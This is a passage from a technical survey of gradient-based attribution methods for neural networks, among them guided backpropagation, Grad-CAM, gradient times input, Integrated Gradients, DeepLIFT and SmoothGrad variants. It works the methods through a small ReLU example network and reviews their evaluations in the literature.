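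The small network shows one way this can happen. Suppose a second class has the score 2h1 − 5h2 + h3, so h2 counts much more heavily against it than against the first class. The plain gradient is (2, −7, −5) for this class and (2, −3, −1) for the first. The guided map is (2, −2, 0) for both, because the classes differ only in a negative weight, which the guided rule discards. DeconvNet's maps for the two classes are also identical.

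### Guided Grad-CAM

One remedy is to take the fine detail from guided backpropagation and the information about the class from somewhere else. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, get the latter from the last convolutional layer, whose units tend to respond to parts of objects and still have a position in the image. If A_k is the k-th feature map in that layer and S_c the score of class c, Grad-CAM computes

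w_k = average over all positions of ∂S_c/∂A_k

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k).

In Grad-CAM, a feature map gets a large weight if raising its activity would raise the class score. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the Grad-CAM paper's networks. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. A pixel is bright in the product only if it is bright in both maps. Multiplying by DeconvNet's map instead gave similar results, but with artefacts.

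Grad-CAM also drops negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues argue probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects. But Grad-CAM drops negative values only after adding up the feature maps, so evidence against the class can first cancel evidence for it. Guided backpropagation drops negative signals at each layer, before they can cancel positive ones.

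Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They showed 43 online workers maps for photographs containing objects from two categories and asked which category each map depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, 53% with DeconvNet and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation maps alone did not help workers identify the class, although the researchers found them more attractive than DeconvNet's.

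Guided backpropagation did better in a second experiment. Another 54 workers saw maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. The more accurate network received an average of 1.00 with guided maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. People can evidently use differences between the networks' guided maps to judge reliability, though the workers may simply have trusted whichever network had the tidier map.

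Selvaraju and colleagues also say that Guided Grad-CAM reveals which details matter, such as the stripes that identify a tiger cat. This claim is less convincing, because their guided maps for "tiger cat" and for the dog in the same photograph were nearly identical. The coarse map shows that the cat's region matters for the class, but the stripes within it come from the guided map, which hardly changes with the class.

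A comparison with occlusion supports the same conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much the score changed and correlated the results with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the product of the two. All three are low, and adding the fine detail of guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM's coarse map barely raises the correlation.

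## Multiplying the gradient by the input

People multiply the gradient by the input to get an explanation that divides the score among the inputs. Each product estimates how much its input added to the score.

### From sensitivity to contribution

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, x1 and x2, that are together worth 1.05x1 + 10x2 after ten years. Someone deciding where to put another dollar needs the gradient, (1.05, 10), which favours the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

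In a linear model with no constant term, input i contributes its weight times its value, w_i x_i, and these contributions add up to the score. Smilkov and colleagues, whose own method smooths the gradient instead, agree that multiplying the gradient by the input makes sense for finding what each input contributed.

Shrikumar and colleagues applied the same idea to deep networks in 2016, using the gradient in place of the weights. If input i has value x_i and gradient g_i, the product x_i g_i is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the input were set to zero. They reported that multiplying by the input substantially improved maps for photographs, though they judged this by eye and displayed only the positive products.

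The small network from the earlier sections has the score 2h1 − h2 + h3, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) and h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1). At the input (2, 1, 0) its gradient is (2, −3, −1), so multiplying each gradient component by its input gives (4, −3, 0). By this measure, x1 contributed 4 to the score, x2 contributed −3 and x3 contributed nothing.

Unlike the plain gradient, the product does not depend on the inputs' units. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the gradient by 100 but multiplies the input's value by 100.

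### When the products add up to the score

The products (4, −3, 0) add up to 1, which is exactly the network's score. This is true of every ReLU network without biases, the constants that most networks add to each unit's sum. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a proof based on what happens when one scales the input:

1. Multiply every input by a positive number k. Without biases, every sum in the first layer is also multiplied by k.
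2. A ReLU preserves the scaling, because max(0, kz) = k × max(0, z). The same argument applies to each later layer, so f(kx) = k f(x).
3. Differentiate both sides with respect to k. The right side gives f(x). By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of x_i times the gradient for input i, taken at kx.
4. Set k = 1. This gives x1g1 + x2g2 + … + xngn = f(x).

In the small network, doubling the input to (4, 2, 0) doubles the score to 2. A bias-free network also scores 0 when every input is 0, so the products satisfy completeness with an all-zero baseline. The proof requires the signed gradient. With absolute values, the products would add up to 7.

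Biases break step 1, because they stay the same when the input grows. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the product are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the product is 10.1. Raising the input by 0.2 therefore raises the credit by 10.1 but the output by only 0.1.

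The missing amount belongs to the biases. If one treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, the proof works again and gives

f(x) = Σ x_i ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j ∂f/∂b_j,

where b_j is the j-th bias. At x = 10.1 the second sum is −10, and 10.1 − 10 = 0.1. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the largest biases in practical networks are often implicit ones, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values. They therefore add the bias terms to the map, which is possible in a convolutional network because each term has a position in the image. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) keeps the total for the biases in a separate column beside the products, and finds that each row then matches its class score up to rounding error.

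Multiplication inside the network also prevents the gradient-times-input products from adding up to the output. The function x1 × x2 equals 1 at (1, 1), but its two products add up to 2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) corrects the same doubling in the gated layers of language models.

### Saturation

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not solve the problem of saturation, even though the product is meant to measure contribution. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the product is also 0. Shrikumar and colleagues state this limitation in their 2017 paper.

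The function f has two biases, both equal to 1, and at x = 2 the bias formula assigns the whole score to the bias outside the ReLU. In a network without biases, the products of gradient and input add up to the score, so they cannot all be zero unless the score is zero.

Even without biases, an individual input that affects the score can have a product of zero. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) if x1 is positive. At (1, 3), the score is 1, the gradient is (1, 0) and the products are (1, 0). The second input's product is 0, although setting that input to zero would lower the score to 0.

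In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the product on DNA. They trained a network to recognise 200-letter sequences that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, the product missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. They attribute DeepLIFT's advantage to biases usually being nonzero. Missing GATA was a real failure because the network needed both patterns to give the right answer, but the example comes from the inventors of the competing method.

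### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deal with saturation by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input x. They average the gradient along the way and multiply the average by the distance each input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x.

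The gradient of f is 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline 0 to x = 2, and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the attribution to x equals the whole score. In general, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, whether or not the network has biases, because adding up the gradient along the line gives the total change in the score.

Integrated gradients takes more computation than gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate the average by computing between 20 and 300 gradients, and used up to 1,000 for a translation system. The user also has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero. For text, this means replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros.

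In a bias-free ReLU network, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. Scaling the input up from zero never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line and the average equals the gradient at the input. For the small network, both methods give (4, −3, 0).

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used this result to get complete attributions from a single backward pass. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. For each, they measured how often the right class was among the five highest scores, and the average difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

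| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The differences that remain without biases come from estimating the average with a limited number of gradients. The results with biases matter more to someone who has to explain an existing network. With differences of 79% to 98%, the product is not a usable shortcut to Integrated Gradients in an ordinary network.

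These results also bear on a theoretical argument for the product. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers all methods that are complete and linear and give zero to inputs the function ignores. It proves that for smooth functions, every such method equals the gradient times (input − baseline) plus a remainder. If the attributions also change at most in proportion to changes in the function, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of inputs, M is the function's largest curvature and L is a constant that depends on the method.

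For a linear function, M is zero and all these methods give the same result as the product. But the bound grows with the number of inputs, and it is of little use for ReLU networks, because the curvature at the corner of a ReLU has no upper limit. Taimeskhanov and Garreau avoid this problem by smoothing the network first, but the less they smooth it, the weaker the bound.

Integrated Gradients can rank inputs differently at two points even when the score follows the same formula at both. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. The second formula applies at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4). Integrated Gradients give (2.5, 3.5) at the first point, which makes x2 look more important, but (10, 6) at the second, which makes x1 look more important.

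Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, and prove that no map can both recover the score and stay constant throughout a region where the network is linear. A linear formula with n inputs has n weights and a constant, and a map with one number per input cannot encode all n + 1 values. People who want contributions can reasonably accept this, since a contribution measured from zero should depend on how the network behaves between zero and the input.

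### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two other well-known methods are closely related to gradient times input. The ε-LRP version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to how much each added to the unit's sum. DeepLIFT, with its Rescale rule, passes back the difference between the score and the score of a reference input, in proportion to how far each unit's inputs differ from their reference values.

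Ancona and colleagues showed that one can compute both by ordinary backpropagation with a different local derivative at each nonlinear unit. If a unit turns the sum z into f(z), and z′ is its sum on the reference input, the methods use:

- gradient times input: the derivative f′(z)
- ε-LRP: f(z) / z
- DeepLIFT (Rescale): (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

After the backward pass, the first two multiply the result by the input, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the input minus the reference.

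For a ReLU, both f(z)/z and the derivative are 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, provided that the biases count as part of each sum and ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, is negligible. Two groups had already proved this in 2016: Shrikumar and colleagues, and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

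DeepLIFT agrees with the product only under stricter conditions. If the network also has no biases and the reference input is all zeros, every z′ is 0 and DeepLIFT's formula becomes f(z)/z. With biases, DeepLIFT can give an input credit even where its gradient is zero. In the saturation example at x = 2, the ReLU's sum falls from 1 at the reference to −1, while its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the sum change is 0.5, and x gets a credit of 1, as with Integrated Gradients.

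With other kinds of units, the methods can give very different results. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 when its summed input z is 0, so f(z)/z becomes enormous when z is close to 0. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated its credit on a few inputs and produced no meaningful map.

### The Sensitivity-n test

If the products are contributions, they should predict the effect of removing several inputs at once. Ancona and colleagues formalized this as a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n inputs, the attributions add up to the fall in the score when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of inputs, this is the same as completeness.

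The small network passes for some groups and fails for others:

| Inputs set to zero | New score | Fall in score | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The product overestimates x1's contribution because h1 switches off when x1 falls below 1, and any further fall has no effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the network behaves like a linear model, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs interact.

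They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each example and each n, they drew 100 random groups of n inputs and correlated the sum of the attributions with the actual fall in the score. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs and averaged the correlations over 1,000 examples per dataset. The tests covered handwritten digits, film reviews and two collections of photographs, with several types of network. For comparison, they included occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the fall in the score.

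Occlusion was the most accurate method for small groups because it is exact for n = 1. Its accuracy declined steadily as the groups grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were more accurate for larger ones. Gradient times input was mostly less accurate than those two, but in some cases, such as a simple digit classifier with tanh units, it matched occlusion more closely than the other gradient methods did. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same results and were almost perfectly accurate, because the network treated each word nearly independently of the others.

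On Inception V3, a large network that classifies photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. People most often draw gradient maps for networks of this kind, so this result limits how much anyone can infer from the signs of individual pixels.

The test also produced evidence against ignoring negative values, as the ReLU masking methods do. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative attributions from an image of a digit, the class score rose, so those pixels had been lowering it. However, the test removes an input by setting it to zero, which is also the baseline the methods used. It therefore measures whether the methods are accurate relative to that baseline, not whether zero is a sensible substitute for a missing pixel.

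### Inputs that are zero

An input of zero gets a product of zero, whatever its gradient. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In the small network, x3 gets 0, although raising it would lower the score.

The same problem occurs with handwritten digits. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues compared maps for a handwritten four. The plain gradient highlighted the gaps at the top and bottom, where extra ink would turn the four into a nine or an eight. The product was almost zero outside the digit because the background pixels were zero.

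Defenders can reply that an input equal to its baseline should score zero, because it has not changed and so cannot have contributed to the difference in output. This makes good sense for DNA, where each position typically has four inputs and only the one for the letter present is set to 1, so a zero means that a letter is absent.

Zero is often the wrong baseline for photographs. If zero stands for black, a black ball disappears from the map even though it is present in the photograph. Many networks subtract an average colour from every pixel beforehand, so zero stands for a shade of grey and a grey ball disappears instead. Multiplying the gradient by (input − baseline) with a white baseline would make the black ball visible, but white objects would disappear.

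Multiplying by the input also makes it hard to tell where a map's sharpness comes from. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge between black and white in the photograph can create an edge in the product even if the gradient has none, and the outline of the input shows through even in maps of networks with random weights. When Kindermans, Müller and colleagues added noise to images of digits, the product's map, which was very crisp for clean images, got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient's map stayed fairly stable. They conclude that using the product means implicitly assuming that the input contains no noise and every part of it is informative.

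### Shifting every input

The product also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show this by adding a constant to the inputs and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's score and gradient for each image stay the same, but the product changes because the input values have changed.

Suppose a developer adds 1 to every input of the small network, so that (2, 1, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1). The differences x1 − x2 and x3 − x1 stay the same, so h1 and h3 need no adjustment. The sum x2 + x3 rises by 2, so h2 needs a bias of −2. With that bias, all three units keep their values and the score is still 1.

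| | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, before and after the shift | 2 | −3 | −1 | |
| Products before the shift | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Products after the shift | 6 | −6 | −1 | −1 |

Before the shift, x1 outweighs x2. After the shift, they cancel, and x3 makes a negative contribution. The products also no longer add up to the score, because the new bias accounts for the missing 2.

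Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues ran the experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two versions, but the maps of gradient times input differed because pixels with a value of 0 drop out. In the first version these pixels are the black background, while in the second they are the white strokes of the digit and the background is −1.

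They then designed a shift to produce a map of their choice. Adding s/g − x to the image x, where g is the gradient and the division is pixel by pixel, makes the product equal a target map s. They tried this on a handwritten digit with a drawing of a cat as the target, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting explanation visibly contained a cat.

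The natural reply is to shift the baseline along with the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) makes this an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when one shifts or stretches both the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. In the small network, the baseline moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so the gradient times (input − baseline) is (2 × 2, −3 × 1, −1 × 0) = (4, −3, 0), the same as before the shift.

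This reply works only for people who know what the shift was. In the digit experiment, the uniform shift did not affect Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted with the images. The same baseline failed when the shift added a cat-shaped pattern, because a uniformly black image does not contain that pattern. Anyone looking at the map would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that a similar distortion would be much harder to spot in a model that processes sound or text.

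Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses whatever the encoding represents as zero as the baseline. Researchers can address this by choosing the baseline deliberately and reporting it. As alternatives to zero, Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. In language models, researchers can sometimes use a second sentence as the baseline, as in attribution patching.

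## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

People average gradients over noisy copies of an input because they believe the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to how the network behaves nearby. The average is still meant to measure sensitivity, but over a wider neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, leaves the backward pass unchanged and runs it once for each of many noisy copies.

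### How SmoothGrad works

Smilkov and colleagues support this view with a plot for one pixel of one photograph. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, too faint for a person to see, and moved gradually from the clean photograph to the noisy one. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't force derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump whenever a unit switches on or off.

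SmoothGrad has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class's score for each copy.
4. Average the n gradients.

If g(x) is the gradient at the input x and ε_k is the noise in the k-th copy, the map is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k g(x + ε_k).

Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest input values. For pixels that run from 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of about 25 to 50. They chose this range by looking at maps, and found that the best noise level varied between photographs. Using more than 50 samples hardly changed how the maps looked.

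This is far more noise than in their plot. Noise of 10% to 20% is plainly visible, and Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that it lowers a classifier's accuracy significantly. The argument about imperceptible fluctuations therefore justifies averaging over a little noise, but not over as much as people use.

In the comparison on 200 random photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the bright pixels stayed on the object. SmoothGrad also seemed best at separating two objects in the same photograph. They judged the maps by eye. They call their explanation for the sharper maps a conjecture and concede that there may be another reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

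### The small network with noise

The small network's score is 2h1 − h2 + h3, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) and h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1). Its plain gradient at the input (2, 1, 0) is (2, −3, −1). Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each input. Each unit's sum combines two inputs, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41.

| Unit | Sum without noise | Share of noisy copies in which it is active | Weight in the score |
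|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 76% | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 76% | −1 |
| h3 | −2 | 8% | 1 |

With enough samples, each unit passes back its weight multiplied by the share of copies in which it is active:

- x1: 0.76 × 2 − 0.08 × 1 = 1.44
- x2: −0.76 × 2 − 0.76 × 1 = −2.28
- x3: −0.76 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 = −0.68

The average gradient is therefore (1.44, −2.28, −0.68). Unit h3, which is inactive at the actual input, now has a small influence, and the two active units have less than before. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, h1 and h2 would almost never switch off, and the result would be almost identical to the plain gradient.

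Noise also helps a little with saturation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2, so its plain gradient there is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16. But this only works if the noise reaches the sloping part. At x = 5 the average gradient is about 0.00003, although changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

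### The gradient of a blurred network

SmoothGrad has an exact meaning. Let f_σ(x) be the average score over noisy copies of x. It is a blurred version of the network, in which each score is a weighted average of the scores nearby. Moving x by a small amount d moves every noisy copy by d too, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes:

gradient of f_σ at x = average of g(x + ε).

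The identity requires the score to be continuous, as it is for ReLU networks. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, use the identity to separate the roles of the two settings. The noise level determines which blurred network the map describes, and the number of samples determines how closely the map matches that network's gradient.

In the small network, blurring with a standard deviation of 1 raises the score at (2, 1, 0) from 1 to 1.25. Increasing x2 from 1 to 1.1 then lowers the blurred score by 0.23, as the average gradient of −2.28 predicts, but lowers the real score by 0.3, as the plain gradient predicts. The plain gradient is therefore the better choice for measuring how the deployed network responds to a small change.

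A blurred network has no corners, so its gradient changes gradually even where the plain gradient jumps, as the small network's plain gradient does when x2 rises past 2. SmoothGrad also satisfies implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same blurred version. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad generally fails completeness.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give the average a second interpretation. Suppose one runs the network on many noisy copies and fits a linear function to the scores by least squares. They prove that, with unlimited samples, the fitted slopes equal the SmoothGrad map. For input i, both are

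covariance of the score and input i, divided by σ².

In one dimension, the plain gradient is the slope of the tangent at the input, and SmoothGrad is the slope of the best-fitting line through the network's outputs near the input. Fitting that line directly is a simplified form of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. Direct fitting doesn't need gradients, but SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples in experiments.

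Agarwal and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast the map can change as the input moves. The limit is proportional to the largest gradient and inversely proportional to σ, so more noise lowers it. Their constant is too small, but doubling it corrects the result. For the function |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1, their limit on the average slope's rate of change is 0.5/σ, but the actual rate at x = 0 is about 0.8/σ.

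The average gradient equals the gradient of the blurred score only if the gradients keep their signs. If half the noisy copies give a derivative of 3 and half give −3, the blurred score is flat, but the average of the absolute values is 3. Smilkov and colleagues average the signed gradients and take absolute values only for display. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad as the average of the absolute values, and point out that this version is no longer the gradient of the blurred score.

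### Seo and colleagues' objection

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand the average as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a single input, the series is

SmoothGrad(x) ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁗′(x) + …,

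where the last term shown uses the fifth derivative. They find no term in it that corresponds to smoothing, only the plain gradient plus higher derivatives, and conclude that Smilkov and colleagues' account is wrong.

But the series as a whole is the smoothing. Take the earlier example of x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. With σ = 0.003, the series multiplies the fluctuating part by

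1 − 4.5 + 10.1 − 15.2 + 17.1 − … = 0.011.

The individual terms are large, but summing them removes 99% of the fluctuation without a separate smoothing term and leaves a slope between 0.89 and 1.11.

The theorem also assumes that the score has several continuous derivatives wherever the noise reaches. A ReLU network's score does not, because it consists of linear pieces joined at corners. Within a piece, every derivative beyond the first is zero, so the series gives the plain gradient at any noise level. For the small network, that is (2, −3, −1), while SmoothGrad's actual value is (1.44, −2.28, −0.68). The whole effect of the noise is in the remainder, and Seo and colleagues' bound on it depends on derivatives that do not exist at the corners.

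They acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, and reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. This doesn't justify the argument, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives, as x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) do. Replacing each ReLU with a slightly rounded version would make all the derivatives exist, but the second and higher derivatives would be nearly zero away from the corners and very large close to them, so the first few terms would still be a poor guide to the average.

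### Squares and variances

Two variants combine the noisy gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients, that is, the average squared distance from their mean. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) introduces VarGrad briefly as a "variance analog to SmoothGrad". With just two noisy copies, the three methods give:

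| Derivatives for one input | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| +3 and +3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| +1 and +3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, the positive and negative gradients cancel in the mean, but their squares do not. In every row, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that is the default in the public SmoothGrad code. People who ran that code without changing the setting may have published squared maps under the name SmoothGrad. The difference matters because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both did far better than the ordinary average in the paper's tests, which removed the highlighted pixels.

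Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, argue for squaring the gradients before averaging them because symmetric noise hides part of the function. At the minimum of x², the slopes on the two sides cancel, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at every noise level, although any change in x changes the output. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 4σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The same cancellation occurs at the peak of a class's score.

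But squaring also preserves the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is meant to remove. For the rippling function in the previous example, adding more noise brings SmoothGrad close to 1, the underlying slope, while SmoothGrad-Squared approaches 51, of which the ripple accounts for 50. If the fluctuations are meaningless, as Smilkov and colleagues suspect, preserving them is a serious flaw.

VarGrad measures only how much the gradient varies across the noisy copies. Seo and colleagues claim that it is independent of the gradient, and they are partly right. Adding 100x1 to a network's score raises every derivative for x1 by 100 but leaves the variance unchanged. In a linear model, VarGrad is zero for every input, however strongly the inputs affect the score. But their formula again fails for ReLU networks. In the saturation example, it predicts a variance of 0, while the actual value is 0.13. Sarpong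 and Commey also describe VarGrad as an estimate of the blurred network's gradient, but it cannot be, because the variance loses the gradient's sign.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found that VarGrad was generally no better than SmoothGrad in tests on images with known evidence. This counts against preferring VarGrad in general.

### Dependence on the noise level

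The noise level σ determines which features of the score stand out in the SmoothGrad map. Suppose the score contains a ripple A sin(kx), where a larger k means a faster ripple. Its slope reaches Ak, so the plain gradient exaggerates fast ripples. Averaging over the noisy copies multiplies the slope by e^(−k²σ²/2), which nearly eliminates the fast ripples. Among ripples of equal height, the one with k = 1/σ therefore has the largest effect on the map.

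Mehrpanah and colleagues call this combination a band-pass filter, after the radio equipment that lets through only a certain range of frequencies. They write that the plain gradient instead reflects "the network's full spectral behavior" (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025).

Mehrpanah and colleagues apply the same analysis to SmoothGrad-Squared, where it is less convincing. Their formula implies that noise suppresses fast ripples there too. But the average square of the slope 10 cos(1000x) settles at 50, not at 0, because squares cannot cancel. They are nevertheless right that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself when σ changes. Consider the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.3x2 at x1 = 2:

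| Noise level σ | SmoothGrad-Squared for x1 | SmoothGrad-Squared for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With little noise, x2 looks far more important than x1, but with more noise, x1 looks more important. Each ranking is correct for the size of neighbourhood it describes, but a user who sees only one cannot tell that the other exists.

To limit users' discretion, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose choosing the σ that maximizes the average squared gradient times σ^(5/2). The problem with their formula also affects this rule. They caution that the rule is meant to extract the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find it relevant. They also propose SpectralLens, which combines maps from several noise levels.

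### Cost and the number of samples

A SmoothGrad map with 50 samples takes 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the saturation example, where the true average is 0.16, the estimate is typically off by 0.05 with 50 samples and by 0.013 with 800.

This error can be hard to see in a picture. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen varied the settings of seven explanation methods on 1,735 photographs that all their networks classified correctly. SmoothGrad maps looked stable between 50 and 800 samples, but the values of individual pixels kept changing. The maps also changed considerably with the noise level.

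Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a robust one, trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the image. As the number of samples rose, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps became more like the robust network's plain gradient. For one photograph, the similarity between the two maps, on a standard measure for images, rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.67 with 50 samples and 0.74 with 800.

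They warn that smoothing can mislead users by making different classifiers look alike. Given the blurred-network identity, the similarity may have a less worrying explanation, since a network trained to ignore small changes should resemble a blurred one. But the warning is fair for anyone who uses SmoothGrad to choose between two networks.

The best settings also depend on the task. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, both SmoothGrad and VarGrad performed best with 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05, so the usual defaults would have understated their performance. Hooker and colleagues used only 15 samples per map, and results from studies with such different settings are difficult to compare.

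Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, avoid most of the computation with a method called SmoothDiff. It works out the average derivative of the nonlinear units and combines these averages through the network, instead of sampling whole gradients. The calculation for the small network used the same idea, multiplying each weight by the share of copies in which its unit is active. Hill and colleagues report a speedup of more than 100 times. But units in different layers of a deep network do not switch independently, so multiplying their averages may not give the exact average of the whole gradient.

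### Noise in the weights

Bykov and colleagues think SmoothGrad works for a different reason. Noise of 10% to 20% is enough to push some copies across the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. They suggest that the score is steepest there and that these copies supply the useful signal. If so, moving the boundary instead of adding noise to the input could also work.

NoiseGrad multiplies every weight in the network by a random number with a mean of 1, computes the gradient at the original input, and averages the gradients over several altered networks. The recommended noise level reduces the network's accuracy above chance by about 5%. For a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, that means a fall to 86%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input, at half the usual level for each.

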